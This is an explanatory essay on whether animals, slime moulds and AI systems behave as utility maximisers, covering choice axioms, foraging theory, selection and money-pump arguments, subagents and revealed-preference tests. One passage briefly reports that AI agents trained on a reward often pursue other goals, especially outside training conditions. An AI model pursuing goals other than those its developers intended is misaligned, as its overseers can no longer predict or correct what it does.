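# Do non-human agents maximise utility? Evidence, explanations and models of their deviations

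## What rationality and utility mean for an agent that is not human

Economists, and later many biologists, describe an agent as something that chooses as if it maximised a utility function, a single scale of value on which every option has a fixed place. Rufous hummingbirds do not always fit this description. *Rational Choice Behavior* (Bateson, 2010) reports an experiment in which the birds chose between an artificial flower with a little strong nectar and another with more but weaker nectar. When the experimenters added a third flower that held less and weaker nectar than the strong-nectar flower, the birds chose the strong-nectar flower more often than before.

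If each option had a fixed value, the third option should have changed nothing or drawn some visits away from the other two. Results like this raise the question of which agents, if any, have a utility function. An agent here is any system that can usefully be described as choosing actions in pursuit of goals, including animals, slime moulds, ant colonies and some computer programs. If such a system has a utility function, an observer can work it out from some of the system's choices and use it to predict others. Otherwise, there may be no answer to what the system wants that holds across situations.

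The theory was developed to describe human consumers, and biologists were slow to test it on other animals. Bateson notes that "rationality" does not appear in the index of the standard 1986 textbook on foraging. She credits Sharoni Shafir, who published his work on honeybees in 1994, with the first experiment designed to test whether animals are rational in the economists' sense.

### Preference, utility and expected utility

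A preference here is a pattern in choices and need not involve any feeling. A starling prefers worms to beetles if it takes worms when both are within reach. Animals seldom make the same choice every time, so experimenters usually treat an option as preferred if the animal takes it in more than half the trials.

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. If a starling prefers worms to beetles and beetles to berries, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 describe its preferences, and so do 300, 12 and 1, because only the order matters.

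The sizes of the utility numbers begin to matter when outcomes are uncertain. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability: EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … Suppose a bird assigns utility 0 to no seeds, 0.7 to three seeds and 1 to ten seeds. A 60% chance of ten seeds, and otherwise none, has an expected utility of 0.6, so the bird will take three seeds for certain instead, although the gamble would bring it six seeds on average. Utility need not rise in proportion to the amount of food, so an animal that dislikes risk can still be maximising expected utility.

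Representation theorems connect the numbers to behaviour. Such a theorem starts from axioms, which are conditions on choices alone, and shows that anything whose choices meet them chooses exactly as a maximiser of some utility function would. This is called as-if maximisation. The observer constructs the function from the choices. The proof relies on no assumptions about brains or calculation, so economists define rational choice as choice compatible with maximising utility, whatever produced it.

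### The axioms

*Completeness* requires that, between any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. A bird would violate it if it ranked all its foods and all its nest sites, but neither preferred one nor was indifferent between a meal now and a nest site now. The violation is hard to see in an experiment because an animal that is forced to choose will take one of the options, and a missing preference then looks like indifference.

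*Transitivity* requires that an agent that prefers A to B, and B to C, also prefers A to C. In Bateson's example, someone who prefers a cherry to a pear and a pear to an apple should prefer the cherry to the apple. For animals that split their choices between options, the axiom has a weak and a strong form. Suppose a bee chooses flower A over B on 70% of trials and B over C on 65%. Weak stochastic transitivity requires it to choose A over C on at least 50% of trials, while strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 70%, the larger of the two earlier figures.

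With a finite list of options, completeness and transitivity are enough to guarantee a utility function. One such function scores each option by counting the options, itself included, that the agent likes no better than it. For the starling, worms score 3, beetles 2 and berries 1. Transitivity ensures that the scores match every preference, because a starling that prefers worms to beetles also prefers worms to anything it likes less than beetles. If the starling preferred berries to worms but kept its other two preferences, each food would score 2. No other numbers would work either, because worms would need a higher number than beetles, beetles a higher number than berries, and berries a higher number than worms.

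Other conditions concern what happens when the menu grows. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA) requires that the preference between two options not depend on which others are present. A diner who picks fish over steak should not switch to steak on learning that there is also soup. The strict form for choice proportions is the constant-ratio rule, which the psychologist Duncan Luce made the basis of a theory of choice in 1959. It fixes the ratio of the two shares as well as their order:

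P(A from {A, B}) / P(B from {A, B}) = P(A from {A, B, C}) / P(B from {A, B, C})

*Regularity* is a weaker condition, under which adding an option must never raise the share of choices that an existing option receives. Schuck-Paim (2003), in *The Starling as a Rational Decision-Maker*, explains why we would expect a foraging bird to satisfy it. Suppose a starling in a field of worms and beetles takes worms on 80% of its opportunities, and then berries ripen. If the starling ignores the berries, the proportions stay the same. If it eats them, it takes worms, beetles or both on a smaller share of its opportunities. The share of worms can rise only if the presence of berries changes what a worm or a beetle is worth.

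A made-up example shows how the two conditions relate. An animal offered only A and B takes A on 60% of trials and B on 40%. The experimenter then adds a third option, C.

| Menu and result | A | B | C | Ratio of A to B | Constant-ratio rule | Regularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B only | 60% | 40% | – | 1.5 | – | – |
| C takes from both in proportion | 48% | 32% | 20% | 1.5 | holds | holds |
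| C takes only from B | 60% | 20% | 20% | 3 | fails | holds |
| C arrives and A gains | 70% | 10% | 20% | 7 | fails | fails |

A breach of regularity always breaches the constant-ratio rule, because if A's share rises when C arrives, less is left for B and the ratio of A to B must change. But the constant-ratio rule can fail while regularity holds. If C takes its whole share from B, the ratio changes although neither A nor B gains. Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025) note in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* that psychologists had evidence against the constant-ratio rule in people by the 1970s. Evidence against regularity came only in 1982, when Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto showed that adding an inferior option, a decoy, could raise the share of an existing one.

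The constant-ratio rule is a questionable requirement. Schuck-Paim imagines a migrating bird that is indifferent between nesting at the centre of an island and at its edge. It finds one free site in the centre and two at the edge. If it picks a region first and then a site, it will choose the centre half the time. The rule requires the centre's share to fall to a third, just because the edge has a second site much like the first.

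The last axiom, *independence*, applies to gambles. Suppose a hummingbird prefers a sweet flower to a dilute one and must choose between two gambles. One gives an even chance of the sweet flower or an empty one, and the other gives an even chance of the dilute flower or an empty one. The empty flower is equally likely in both, so the bird should prefer the gamble with the sweet flower. In general, an agent that prefers A to B should prefer a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise to one that gives B with probability p and C otherwise, for any C and any p above zero. Independence is easy to confuse with IIA, which is about an extra option on the menu rather than an extra outcome that both gambles share.

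John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that an agent satisfying completeness, transitivity, independence and a technical continuity condition ranks gambles by their expected utility. Their proof also suggests how to measure utility. We can set the utility of no seeds at 0 and of ten seeds at 1, then offer the bird a choice between three seeds for certain and a gamble that yields either ten seeds or none. If the bird becomes indifferent when the chance of ten reaches 70%, the utility of three seeds is 0.7. The theorem takes the probabilities as given, but Leonard Savage extended the approach in 1954 to cases where the objective probabilities are unknown, using the agent's own subjective ones (Veit, 2024, *What to make of intransitive preferences?*). This is closer to the position of a wild animal, which isn't told the probabilities.

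### Three meanings of rationality

An agent that meets these axioms is rational in one sense of the word. The behavioural ecologist Alex Kacelnik argued in 2006 that nobody could say whether animals are rational until they had said which sense they meant, and he separated three:

- Process rationality (his PP-rationality, after philosophy and psychology) is a matter of reaching beliefs or decisions by appropriate reasoning.
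- Economic rationality (E-rationality) is the consistency of choices with the maximisation of one stable utility function.
- Biological rationality (B-rationality) is behaviour that maximises Darwinian fitness in the environment where it evolved.

Economic rationality depends on how an agent's choices compare with one another, hardly at all on any single choice, and not on the goal. Melis and Monsó (2023) conclude in *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?* that an addict who maximises drug intake therefore counts as economically rational. Biological rationality does depend on the goal, but they find it too broad for the old philosophical question of what sets humans apart, since every evolutionarily successful organism would qualify, including plants. Behavioural ecologists rarely test biological rationality. According to Bateson, they assume that behaviour ultimately serves fitness and ask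 which short-term proxy for fitness the animal maximises, such as its net rate of energy intake.

Behaviour can be biologically rational without being economically rational, and the reverse is also possible. *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?* (Berg and Gigerenzer, 2006), a comment on a chapter by Kacelnik and two colleagues, picks out an example of each. The first is an animal that keeps trying poorer food sources to find out whether they have improved. The animal gives up some energy now and its choices can look intransitive, but it benefits from them. Schuck-Paim shows how the same habit violates the constant-ratio rule. Suppose a bird spends 80 of every 100 choices on the best patch and 20 on checking the only other one. If a third patch opens and the bird splits its 20 checks equally between the two poorer patches, the ratio of best to second patch rises from 4 to 8, though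 the bird values each patch exactly as before.

Conversely, Berg and Gigerenzer cite female ruffs, which are wading birds, as worse off when they conform to the constant-ratio rule. A variant of the island case suggests how following the rule can harm an animal. Suppose the central site is better, and the bird picks it 60% of the time over a single edge site. With three edge sites available, the rule reduces the centre's share to a third, so most birds end up in the worse region because it has more vacancies. This counts more against the constant-ratio rule than against maximising, since a bird that always took the best site would avoid the problem. The addict is a clearer example of an agent that is consistent but does not benefit from it.

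Berg and Gigerenzer also raise a logical difficulty. Kacelnik and his colleagues define biological rationality as consistent maximisation of fitness. Since that means consistently maximising something, biological rationality ought to imply economic rationality. Yet the animal that samples poor patches seems to be biologically rational without being economically rational. Whether its choices are consistent depends on how the observer describes the options. They are inconsistent if the options are only food, but may be consistent if the options also include the information the animal gains. Similarly, an economist can treat someone who eats an apple on Monday and an orange on Tuesday as consistent by counting Monday's apple and Tuesday's apple as different goods. But an observer who may redescribe the options after each inconsistent result can make any behaviour consistent. The claim that an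 animal maximises utility therefore has content only if the observer fixes the list of options beforehand.

### Testing choices without settling how the animal thinks

Process rationality is much harder to test, as experiments on *transitive inference* show. Transitive inference is working out a relation from other known relations, as when a baboon that knows A outranks B and B outranks C infers that A outranks C. Experimenters train an animal on neighbouring pairs from a series of five stimuli, rewarding it for choosing A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. They then present B and D together for the first time, and most animals prefer B. This could be inference, since training rewarded the choice of B and of D equally often. But Bateson explains that B had appeared with A, which was always rewarded, and D with E, which never was. If a stimulus acquires some of the value of the one it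 appears with, the animal will favour B without having inferred anything.

Bateson concludes that simpler mechanisms could explain nearly all the evidence of process rationality in animals. Melis and Monsó, however, argue that some species can respond to signs that their earlier evidence was unreliable, which they take to be a mark of reflective thought.

*Transitivity of choice* can be tested without settling that dispute. The experimenter offers A with B, B with C and A with C, and counts how often the animal takes each option. The result is informative whether the animal reasoned, followed a habit or did something else, so the test also works on organisms that nobody thinks can reason. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell without a nervous system. *Thoughts from the forest floor* (Reid, 2023) describes how food makes the nearby part of the cell pulse faster and soften,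 and how the cell's contents flow towards it. An experimenter can still set two foods in front of the slime mould and record which one it covers.

### Computing utilities, behaving as if, and ought

People who say that an agent maximises utility may mean that it computes utilities, that it behaves as if it did, or that it ought to. The as-if claim is the main subject here because choice experiments test it directly. Evidence that an agent computes utilities has to come at least partly from inside the agent, such as from recordings of nerve cells or from a program's code.

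An agent can behave as if it maximised utility without computing utility. If the slime mould always flowed toward the richer food, its choices would satisfy transitivity even if the cell stored no values. An animal that does assign a fixed value to every option may still break the constant-ratio rule if it perceives those values with some error and takes whichever option seems best. Schuck-Paim cites John Yellott's 1977 proof that, on menus of more than two options, such an animal will obey the rule only if its errors follow a double exponential distribution. Animal perception does not seem to work that way; in most species that psychologists have tested, errors grow in proportion to the size of the thing perceived. Perceptual error cannot break regularity, however, as long as adding an option does not change how the animal perceives the others, because the added option can stop another from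 seeming best but can never help it to. A breach of regularity, like the hummingbirds', is therefore stronger evidence against a fixed scale of value than a breach of the constant-ratio rule.

Whether an agent *ought* to satisfy the axioms is a separate dispute, and counting choices will not settle it. Berg and Gigerenzer, who think the axioms are a poor standard of good sense, describe a shopper who prefers A to B and B to C but has little time to read a long catalogue. The shopper looks only at the first and last items and takes the better one. If the catalogue opens with C and closes with B, the shopper takes B, although A is in the middle. If the same items are reordered so that the catalogue opens with A and closes with C, the shopper takes A. These choices contradict each other, but the rule is still a good one if the shopper's time is valuable enough. The philosopher Donald Davidson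 defended transitivity by comparing preference to length, arguing that if "longer than" were not transitive, it would be unclear what measuring length meant. Veit treats transitivity as an idealisation that suits some models and misleads in others, and sides with neither camp.

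## Why anyone expects non-human agents to maximise utility

The axioms don't imply that a hummingbird or a slime mould will satisfy them. Biologists who expect it usually argue that natural selection should favour organisms that choose well. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers more often argue that an agent with inconsistent preferences is exploitable, because it will accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off, and that competition should therefore make such agents rare.

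### The argument from natural selection

The argument runs as follows:

1. Animals of the same species differ in the rules by which they choose food, mates and places to live.
2. Offspring tend to inherit their parents' rules.
3. Some rules lead to more surviving offspring than others, and those rules become more common.
4. After enough generations, nearly every animal in the species follows the best rule available.
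5. The best rule is the one that leaves the most offspring, so the animals choose as if they were trying to maximise their fitness.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, calls this way of thinking the "individual as maximizing agent" analogy, a name he takes from the biologist Alan Grafen. The analogy doesn't presuppose intelligence, so a biologist can apply it to a plant. If animals do act as if they maximise fitness, then each option's effect on fitness serves as its utility. An animal that always takes the option with the best effect chooses transitively, because the effects can be ranked as numbers.

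Biologists assume that an animal maximises a proxy for its number of descendants, such as its rate of energy gain, because neither they nor the animal can work out how many descendants it will gain from eating a beetle.

### Optimal foraging theory

Optimal foraging theory uses this assumption to predict how animals forage. A modeller chooses a currency, usually energy gained per unit of time, and lists what the animal can do. The modeller then calculates which behaviour yields the most of that currency and compares it with what a real animal does. *Optimal Foraging Theory* (Pyke, 2019) reviews the theory's foundations and record after its first 50 years.

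Suppose a bird meets two kinds of worm. A large one contains 10 units of energy and takes 5 seconds to catch and eat, and a small one contains 3 units and takes 3 seconds. The large worm yields 2 units per second of handling and the small one yields 1, so the bird should take every large worm it meets. Whether it should bother with a small one depends on how long it must search for the next large one. If the search takes 10 seconds on average, a diet of large worms alone brings 10 units every 15 seconds, or 0.67 per second. A small worm beats that, so the bird should eat both kinds. If the search takes only 4 seconds, large worms alone bring 10 units every 9 seconds, or 1.11 per second, and the bird should ignore the small ones, however many there are. In general, the poorer prey is worth taking only if

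E₂ / h₂ > E₁ / (s + h₁)

where E is the energy in each prey item, h the time to handle it and s the average search time for the richer prey.

Berec, Krivan and Berec (2003), in *Are great tits (Parus major) really optimal foragers?*, tested this model by offering great tits two types of mealworm on a conveyor belt, in random order and at four rates of delivery. The birds took the more profitable type in 95% of cases. In 77% of cases, their response to the other type did not differ statistically from attacking every one, which is optimal under the model only while the more profitable type is scarce.

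Another model, the marginal value theorem, concerns when to leave a patch of food. Suppose a patch yields 10 units in the first minute, then 6, 3 and 1, and the next patch is two minutes away. A bird that leaves after one minute gets 10 units every three minutes, or 3.3 per minute. It averages 4 per minute if it leaves after two minutes, 3.8 after three and 3.3 after four. It should leave after two, because a third minute in the patch would yield only 3 units, less than the 4 per minute it can average by moving on.

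Nonacs (2001) reviewed 26 quantitative tests of the marginal value theorem and found that animals deviated from the predicted optimum in 23, usually by staying too long. This may be partly because payoff rates are hard to measure, both for a researcher and for an animal that has to sample a changing environment. The mistake may also do little harm. In the example above, a bird that stays a minute too long loses only 5% of its intake, and selection against so small a loss is weak.

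Pierce and Ollason (1987), in *Eight reasons why optimal foraging theory is a complete waste of time*, went further and argued that nobody can test whether animals are optimal. Their view is understandable, because if a bird stays in a patch longer than a model predicts, a modeller can add the danger of flying between patches, or replace energy with protein, until the model fits. The same problem arises when someone redescribes an animal's options after each inconsistent choice, and the remedy is again to fix the currency and the constraints beforehand. The tests that Nonacs reviewed show that a model with a definite prediction can fail, but no experiment can refute the looser claim that animals are optimal at something.

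### Weak points in the argument

Selection acts on rules, and a good rule can produce bad choices. Suppose a rule saves a bird one second on each of a thousand ordinary choices but wastes a hundred seconds on one rare choice. The bird is 900 seconds better off, so the rule will spread, and birds that use it will make a mistake whenever the rare choice comes up. Selection therefore gives us no reason to expect good choices in situations that an animal's ancestors seldom met, which may include the laboratory.

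Genetics can also stop the best type from taking over. Birch discusses the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. People with one copy resist malaria, people with two copies have anaemia, and people with none lack the protection. If everyone in a malarial region had one copy, everyone would be as fit as possible. But on average a quarter of their children would have two copies and another quarter would have none. The population settles instead at a stable mixture in which many people are less fit than they could be. A decision rule that depended on a pair of genes in this way would never become universal.

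Biologists have looked for a general proof that selection raises fitness in spite of such cases. Ronald Fisher's "fundamental theorem" of 1930 looks like one. For a species with separate generations, it can be written

ΔW = V / W

where W is the population's mean fitness and V is the additive genetic variance in fitness, roughly the variation that comes from the separate effects of genes. A variance cannot be negative, so mean fitness apparently never falls. But Birch explains that ΔW here is only part of the change. It is the change that would occur if each gene kept the same average effect on fitness from one generation to the next. Selection alters those effects by altering which other genes are common, and the total change can be negative. Moran constructed a model in 1964, with genes at two locations, in which mean fitness declines over time. *Wright's Adaptive Landscape, Fisher's Fundamental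 Theorem* concludes that selection pushes a population uphill only under particular conditions, which makes it misleading to liken selection to goal-directed choice.

Grafen instead linked changes in gene frequencies to the choices of individuals. One of his proofs shows that if selection has nothing to favour among the possible genes and available behaviours, every individual is behaving optimally. Birch accepts the proof but doubts that it can be used to predict where evolution ends up. The imaginary population in which everyone has one sickle-cell gene meets Grafen's condition but would not last beyond one generation, while the stable mixture does not meet it. Grafen's proofs also assume that no mutations occur, although a mutation might free a population from a genetic trap.

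Peter Hammerstein's "streetcar theory" relies on that. He suggests that an evolving population is like a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before its last. A genetic obstacle can hold it at one of them until a new mutation sets it moving again, such as one that protects against malaria without causing anaemia. At the final stop, each individual does as well as it can, given what the others are doing. Birch cautions that getting there may take a very long time, and that the environment has to stay much the same while the right mutations turn up. A species that has recently colonised a new habitat may still be near the beginning of this process.

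The best behaviour may also depend on what others in the population do. In some species, three strategies beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Each spreads while the strategy it beats is common, then declines as the one that beats it spreads. Selection operates throughout, but the population never converges on a best strategy.

Even without these complications, selection need not favour the rule with the highest expected number of offspring. Suppose wet and dry years alternate. Plants with a bold rule for when to germinate leave 3 offspring each in a wet year and 0.2 in a dry one, an average of 1.6. Plants with a cautious rule leave 1.2 every year. Over one wet and one dry year, the number of bold plants is multiplied by 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 and the number of cautious plants by 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44, so the cautious rule spreads although its average is lower. Over many generations,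 selection favours the rule with the highest geometric mean number of offspring, and *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk* points out that maximising a geometric mean suits only an individual with a logarithmic utility function.

A gene that made half its carriers bold and half cautious would do better still. It would multiply by 2.1 in the wet year and 0.7 in the dry one, or 1.47 over the two. So selection can favour organisms that in effect toss a coin. An expected utility maximiser never gains by tossing a coin, because its best option is always at least as good. An observer could therefore easily mistake this well-adapted plant for an inconsistent one.

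Researchers also disagree about what social animals would maximise. A worker ant that never breeds is not maximising its own offspring. Grafen proposes inclusive fitness, which also counts an individual's effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by how closely related they are. Lehmann and colleagues defined three possible utility functions for social organisms. *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness* replies that none of the three matches W. D. Hamilton's original definition of inclusive fitness, and offers a fourth, which organisms maximise at equilibrium if they can mix their strategies at random.

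Finally, an animal that follows the fittest rule need not have fitness as its goal. A taste for sugar helps an animal whose only sweet food is ripe fruit, but the animal will still have that taste if someone offers it syrup. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a similar mismatch in AI. Developers train an agent by scoring its actions with a numerical reward, but the trained agent often pursues something else, especially in circumstances unlike its training.

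An animal with a mismatch like this can still have a utility function, but we can't deduce that function from fitness. The animal may also have several rough goals, one for each problem its ancestors faced, with no common scale for weighing them. Economic models of how preferences evolve tend to rule this out by assumption. *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, for instance, assumes that individuals can rank all their options, so it can help explain which ranking evolves but not why they have one.

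Birch concludes that theory alone may never show that organisms maximise fitness. He suggests that biologists look for the conditions under which organisms would do so, then show that those conditions held while a particular trait evolved. On that approach, the argument is strongest for choices that an animal makes many times a day, in surroundings that have long stayed the same, with payoffs that depend little on its neighbours. Some foraging comes close to meeting these conditions, but choices among unfamiliar foods in a cage do not.

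### The argument from exploitation

The argument from exploitation does not depend on an agent's ancestry, so people apply it to companies, markets and AI systems as well as animals. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will give up one unit of money or energy to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A and 10 units, and meets a trader.

| Trade | Agent gives up | Agent receives | Units left |
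|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 10 |
| 1 | A and 1 unit | C | 9 |
| 2 | C and 1 unit | B | 8 |
| 3 | B and 1 unit | A | 7 |

The agent preferred what it received in every trade, yet it now has A again and is 3 units poorer. If it keeps trading, it loses its last unit in the tenth trade. Philosophers call such a sequence a *money pump*.

The rest of the argument is that agents that violate the axioms will accept trades that guarantee a loss, so competition removes them or their designers correct them. The agents that remain satisfy the axioms, and by the representation theorems they behave as if they maximised expected utility. Levine gives a cautious version, in which competition "may" select for agents that we can model as maximisers even if nobody designed them that way.

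The pump in the table shows only that cyclic preferences are costly. An agent without them may still fail to maximise expected utility, because it may have no preference between some options or may treat gambles however it likes. The argument therefore needs a separate pump for each of the other axioms. Where nobody supplies the probabilities, it must also show that the agent's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability.

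*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) examines the argument as a prediction about future AI, and most of its objections apply equally well to animals. It begins with continuity, the technical condition in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. An agent violates continuity if, for instance, it prefers A to B and B to C but would rather have B for certain than any gamble that might give it C, even one that gives A 99.99% of the time. Such an agent will pay a penny to escape a 10% risk of C, a 1% risk or even a 0.01% risk. This may be odd, but the agent gets something for its penny each time, so its loss is not guaranteed, and nobody has found a true money pump for continuity.

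The money pump argument for completeness is also disputed. Suppose an agent has no preference between A and B, or between B and A−, which is A with a unit missing, but prefers A to A−. It might swap A for B and then B for A−, and end up a unit worse off. But its preferences don't require either swap, and it can protect itself by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up. Bales notes the dispute but suspects that the argument works well enough for predicting behaviour.

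He then asks whether a capable agent would avoid exploitation. Companies face fierce competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote. Suppose that on a three-person board, Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each director's preferences can be consistent, but the board has the same cyclic preferences as the agent in the table. Since boards continue to vote this way, Bales infers that the cycles seldom do serious harm or that voting has advantages that outweigh the harm.

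Consistency has disadvantages too. Calculating expected utilities over a detailed picture of the world is computationally intractable, and effort spent on removing contradictions might be better spent on learning more. More intelligence may not make an agent more consistent, because an agent that makes finer distinctions has more preferences that could contradict each other. Bales cites Keith Stanovich's observation that many non-human animals come close to satisfying the axioms that people break in various ways.

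Even if an agent avoided every money pump, we would learn nothing from the fact that it maximised expected utility unless we knew something about its utility function. Bales notes that an observer can redescribe the options, for example by treating Monday's apple and Tuesday's apple as different goods, until even the victim of a money pump counts as a perfect maximiser that wants something different at each moment.

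Bales accepts only a weaker claim, that the risk of exploitation pushes agents towards behaving like expected utility maximisers mainly in the situations they are likely to meet, and above all where someone might exploit them.

### Does a wild animal ever meet a trader?

Bales points out that nobody benefits from immunity to a hypothetical exploiter. To run a money pump, someone has to know the victim's preferences, want to exploit them and be able to supply the goods. Few wild animals, if any, seem to face such a trader. Animals do exploit one another, but by other means. A cuckoo lays its egg in a reed warbler's nest, and the warbler feeds the chick as its own. Transitive preferences would not protect the warbler, because the cuckoo relies on false information. Bales observes that people mostly exploit each other in similar ways, through deceit, threats or superior knowledge.

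Cyclic preferences could also harm an animal without a trader, because of how its surroundings are laid out. Suppose a bird has cyclic preferences among three bushes and uses a unit of energy on each flight. If it can see only one other bush from each perch, and always prefers that bush to the one it is in, it will fly in circles until it is exhausted. Natural selection would quickly remove such preferences. But if the bushes were in the opposite order, the bird would always prefer the bush it was in, so it would stay put and its cyclic preferences would do it no harm. We should therefore expect animals to be free of the inconsistencies that regularly harm them in their surroundings, but we have no particular reason to expect them to be free of others.

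### Selection theorems

A money pump shows that an agent can lose, but we can predict that such agents will be rare only if some process removes them. John Wentworth (2021), in *Selection Theorems*, proposes studying the agents' losses and the selection process together. He uses *selection theorem* to mean a result about what kinds of agent a selection process will favour across a broad class of environments. The process might be natural selection, the training of an AI system or competition for profit. One of his examples is the Kelly criterion, a rule for gamblers. Those who do best in the long run bet as if they were maximising the expected logarithm of their money, and the cautious plants win for the same reason.

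The results that link expected utility to avoiding *dominated* strategies are further examples. A strategy is dominated if some alternative is better in one respect and at least as good in every other. If evolution selects for organisms with undominated strategies, it selects for organisms that we can represent as maximising expected utility. Wentworth thinks this inference is valid but relies on hidden assumptions that are too strong for real agents, including people. In a discussion of the essay, the AI researcher Rohin Shah adds that the argument works only if there is a resource like money, which the agent values only for what it can get with it. Energy is close to such a resource for an animal, although a bird that stores too much of it as fat will struggle to fly.

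One assumption Wentworth rejects is that the agent has no internal state. His earlier essay *Why Subagents?* (2019) describes a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. His main example is financial markets. What a market will buy at given prices depends on how wealth is spread among its traders, which an outsider can't see from the prices. Such a system may have no preference between two states and keep whichever it is in, whereas an indifferent agent would swap freely in either direction.

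### Two subagents with a veto

Wentworth showed that any preferences without cycles over a finite set of states match those of a committee whose members each maximise their own utility and must all agree to a change. He called the members *subagents*. A later essay, *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), has a worked example in which two people, David and John, share a pizza and have these utilities:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
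|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David start with a cheese pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. Suppose they are offered mushroom, then anchovy, then pepperoni. They accept the mushroom, John vetoes the anchovy, and they both accept the pepperoni. If the anchovy comes first, they accept it, and David then vetoes both the mushroom and the pepperoni. So they end up with pepperoni or anchovy depending on the order of the same three offers.

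No trader can money-pump this pair. They accept only swaps that make both of them better off, so they can never return to a pizza they have given up. Yet no utility function describes them. If we give mushroom and anchovy the same utility because the pair will not swap either for the other, we must give pepperoni that utility too, because they will not swap anchovy for pepperoni or the reverse. But both of them prefer pepperoni to mushroom. The pair does not maximise David's or John's utility either, since David would swap pepperoni for anchovy and John would swap anchovy for mushroom.

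An animal could work in a similar way, with one drive for food and another for safety, each able to block a move that makes things worse by its own measure. Its choices would never form a cycle, but an experimenter would not find a utility function for it.

Wentworth later changed his mind about how stable such a system would be. The AI researcher Nate Soares persuaded him that a committee with vetoes avoids sure losses but passes up sure gains. Suppose one offer takes 1 unit from John and gives David 3, and another takes 1 unit from David and gives John 3. John vetoes the first and David vetoes the second, although accepting both would leave each of them 2 units better off.

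*Why Not Subagents?* applies this to the pizzas. Before any offers arrive, John agrees to stop vetoing some swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and in return David agrees to stop vetoing some swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. They decide at random whether each promise takes effect, with the odds set so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. Suppose they would have finished with mushroom 30% of the time, anchovy 30% and pepperoni 40%, and the agreement changes this to 20%, 30% and 50%. David's average utility rises from 2.0 to 2.1 and John's from 2.1 to 2.2. If both promises take full effect, the pair ranks all five pizzas in the order sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese, and so has a utility function. The essay argues that any system with gaps of this kind has a reason to keep making such agreements until it maximises a single utility function.

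The essay also lists weak points in this argument. David and John may disagree about which offers are likely, in which case no agreement may suit them both. The value of holding a particular pizza may change as new information arrives. David and John are also oddly short-sighted when they trade, given how far-sighted they are when they make the agreement. This mismatch makes sense if something else sets their preferences in advance, and the essay suggests a designer or evolution.

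Most economists deny that real markets behave like a single utility maximiser, so even traders who can sign contracts seem to miss some of these gains. There are no contracts between an animal's drives, so natural selection would have to produce the gains by changing how the drives are balanced. It could do so only if animals inherited differences in how readily one drive gives way to another, and if they faced the same kinds of choice for long enough to make one balance better than the rest.

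## How to test for a utility function without asking

Evolutionary theory gives us reasons to expect some animals to choose consistently in some situations, but only observation can show whether a particular animal does. An experimenter can't ask a hummingbird what it prefers. Economists have a similar problem with shoppers, and in 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed that they look only at what people buy. A shopper who buys one basket of goods when another was affordable reveals a preference for the first. Economists use *revealed preference theory* to work out which patterns of purchases a utility maximiser could have produced. The same reasoning applies to any agent that can spend a budget, such as a monkey with tokens or a language model with imaginary money.

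### A pair of choices that no utility function explains

Suppose a chooser has 8 coins to spend on fruit. When oranges cost 2 coins each and apples cost 1, it buys 3 oranges and 2 apples. The next day the prices are swapped, and it buys 2 oranges and 3 apples.

| Bundle | Cost on day 1 (orange 2, apple 1) | Cost on day 2 (orange 1, apple 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 oranges, 2 apples | 8 (bought) | 7 |
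| 2 oranges, 3 apples | 7 | 8 (bought) |

On day 1 the chooser could have bought 2 oranges and 3 apples for 7 coins and spent its last coin on a fourth apple. It bought 3 oranges and 2 apples instead, so it must like them at least as much as 2 oranges and 4 apples, and therefore more than 2 oranges and 3 apples. On day 2 it could have bought 3 oranges and 2 apples for 7 coins and spent its last coin on a fourth orange, but it bought 2 oranges and 3 apples. By the same reasoning, it must like 2 oranges and 3 apples more than 3 oranges and 2 apples. Each bundle would need a higher utility than the other, so no utility function that rises with quantity fits both purchases. This conclusion requires only that the chooser prefers more fruit to less and that its tastes stayed the same overnight.

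The *Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference*, or GARP, rules out contradictions of this kind. Buying bundle x reveals a preference for x over y if y cost no more than x at the time, and a strict preference if y cost less. A chooser violates GARP if its revealed preferences form a chain from x to y and it also reveals a strict preference for y over x. The chain has only one link in the fruit example, but it can be longer.

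Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when maximising some utility function that rises with quantity could have produced it. This is a representation theorem like those for transitive choices and for gambles, but it also uses amounts and prices. An observer who finds no violation can construct such a utility function from the data.

The test works only if the budgets cross, meaning that each allows some bundles that the other does not. If the budget grew from 8 coins to 12 while prices stayed the same, the chooser could not contradict itself, because any bundle that used up the 12 coins would have been unaffordable with 8. To make the budgets cross, an experimenter has to change the goods' relative prices.

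### How bad a violation is, and how easy it is to avoid one

GARP is a yes-or-no condition, and an animal that makes one small slip in a hundred choices fails it. Afriat later proposed an index of how serious the violations are. We pretend that the chooser had only a fraction e of its budget, and count a purchase as revealing a strict preference over another bundle only if that bundle cost less than the reduced budget. In the fruit example the bundle not bought cost 7 coins each day, so the contradiction remains as long as

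7 < 8e, which means e > 7/8 = 0.875

At e = 0.875, each of those bundles costs exactly the reduced budget. The purchases no longer reveal strict preferences, since the chooser might like the two bundles equally, and the contradiction disappears. *Afriat's efficiency index* is the highest e at which the choices pass the test, so this chooser scores 0.875.

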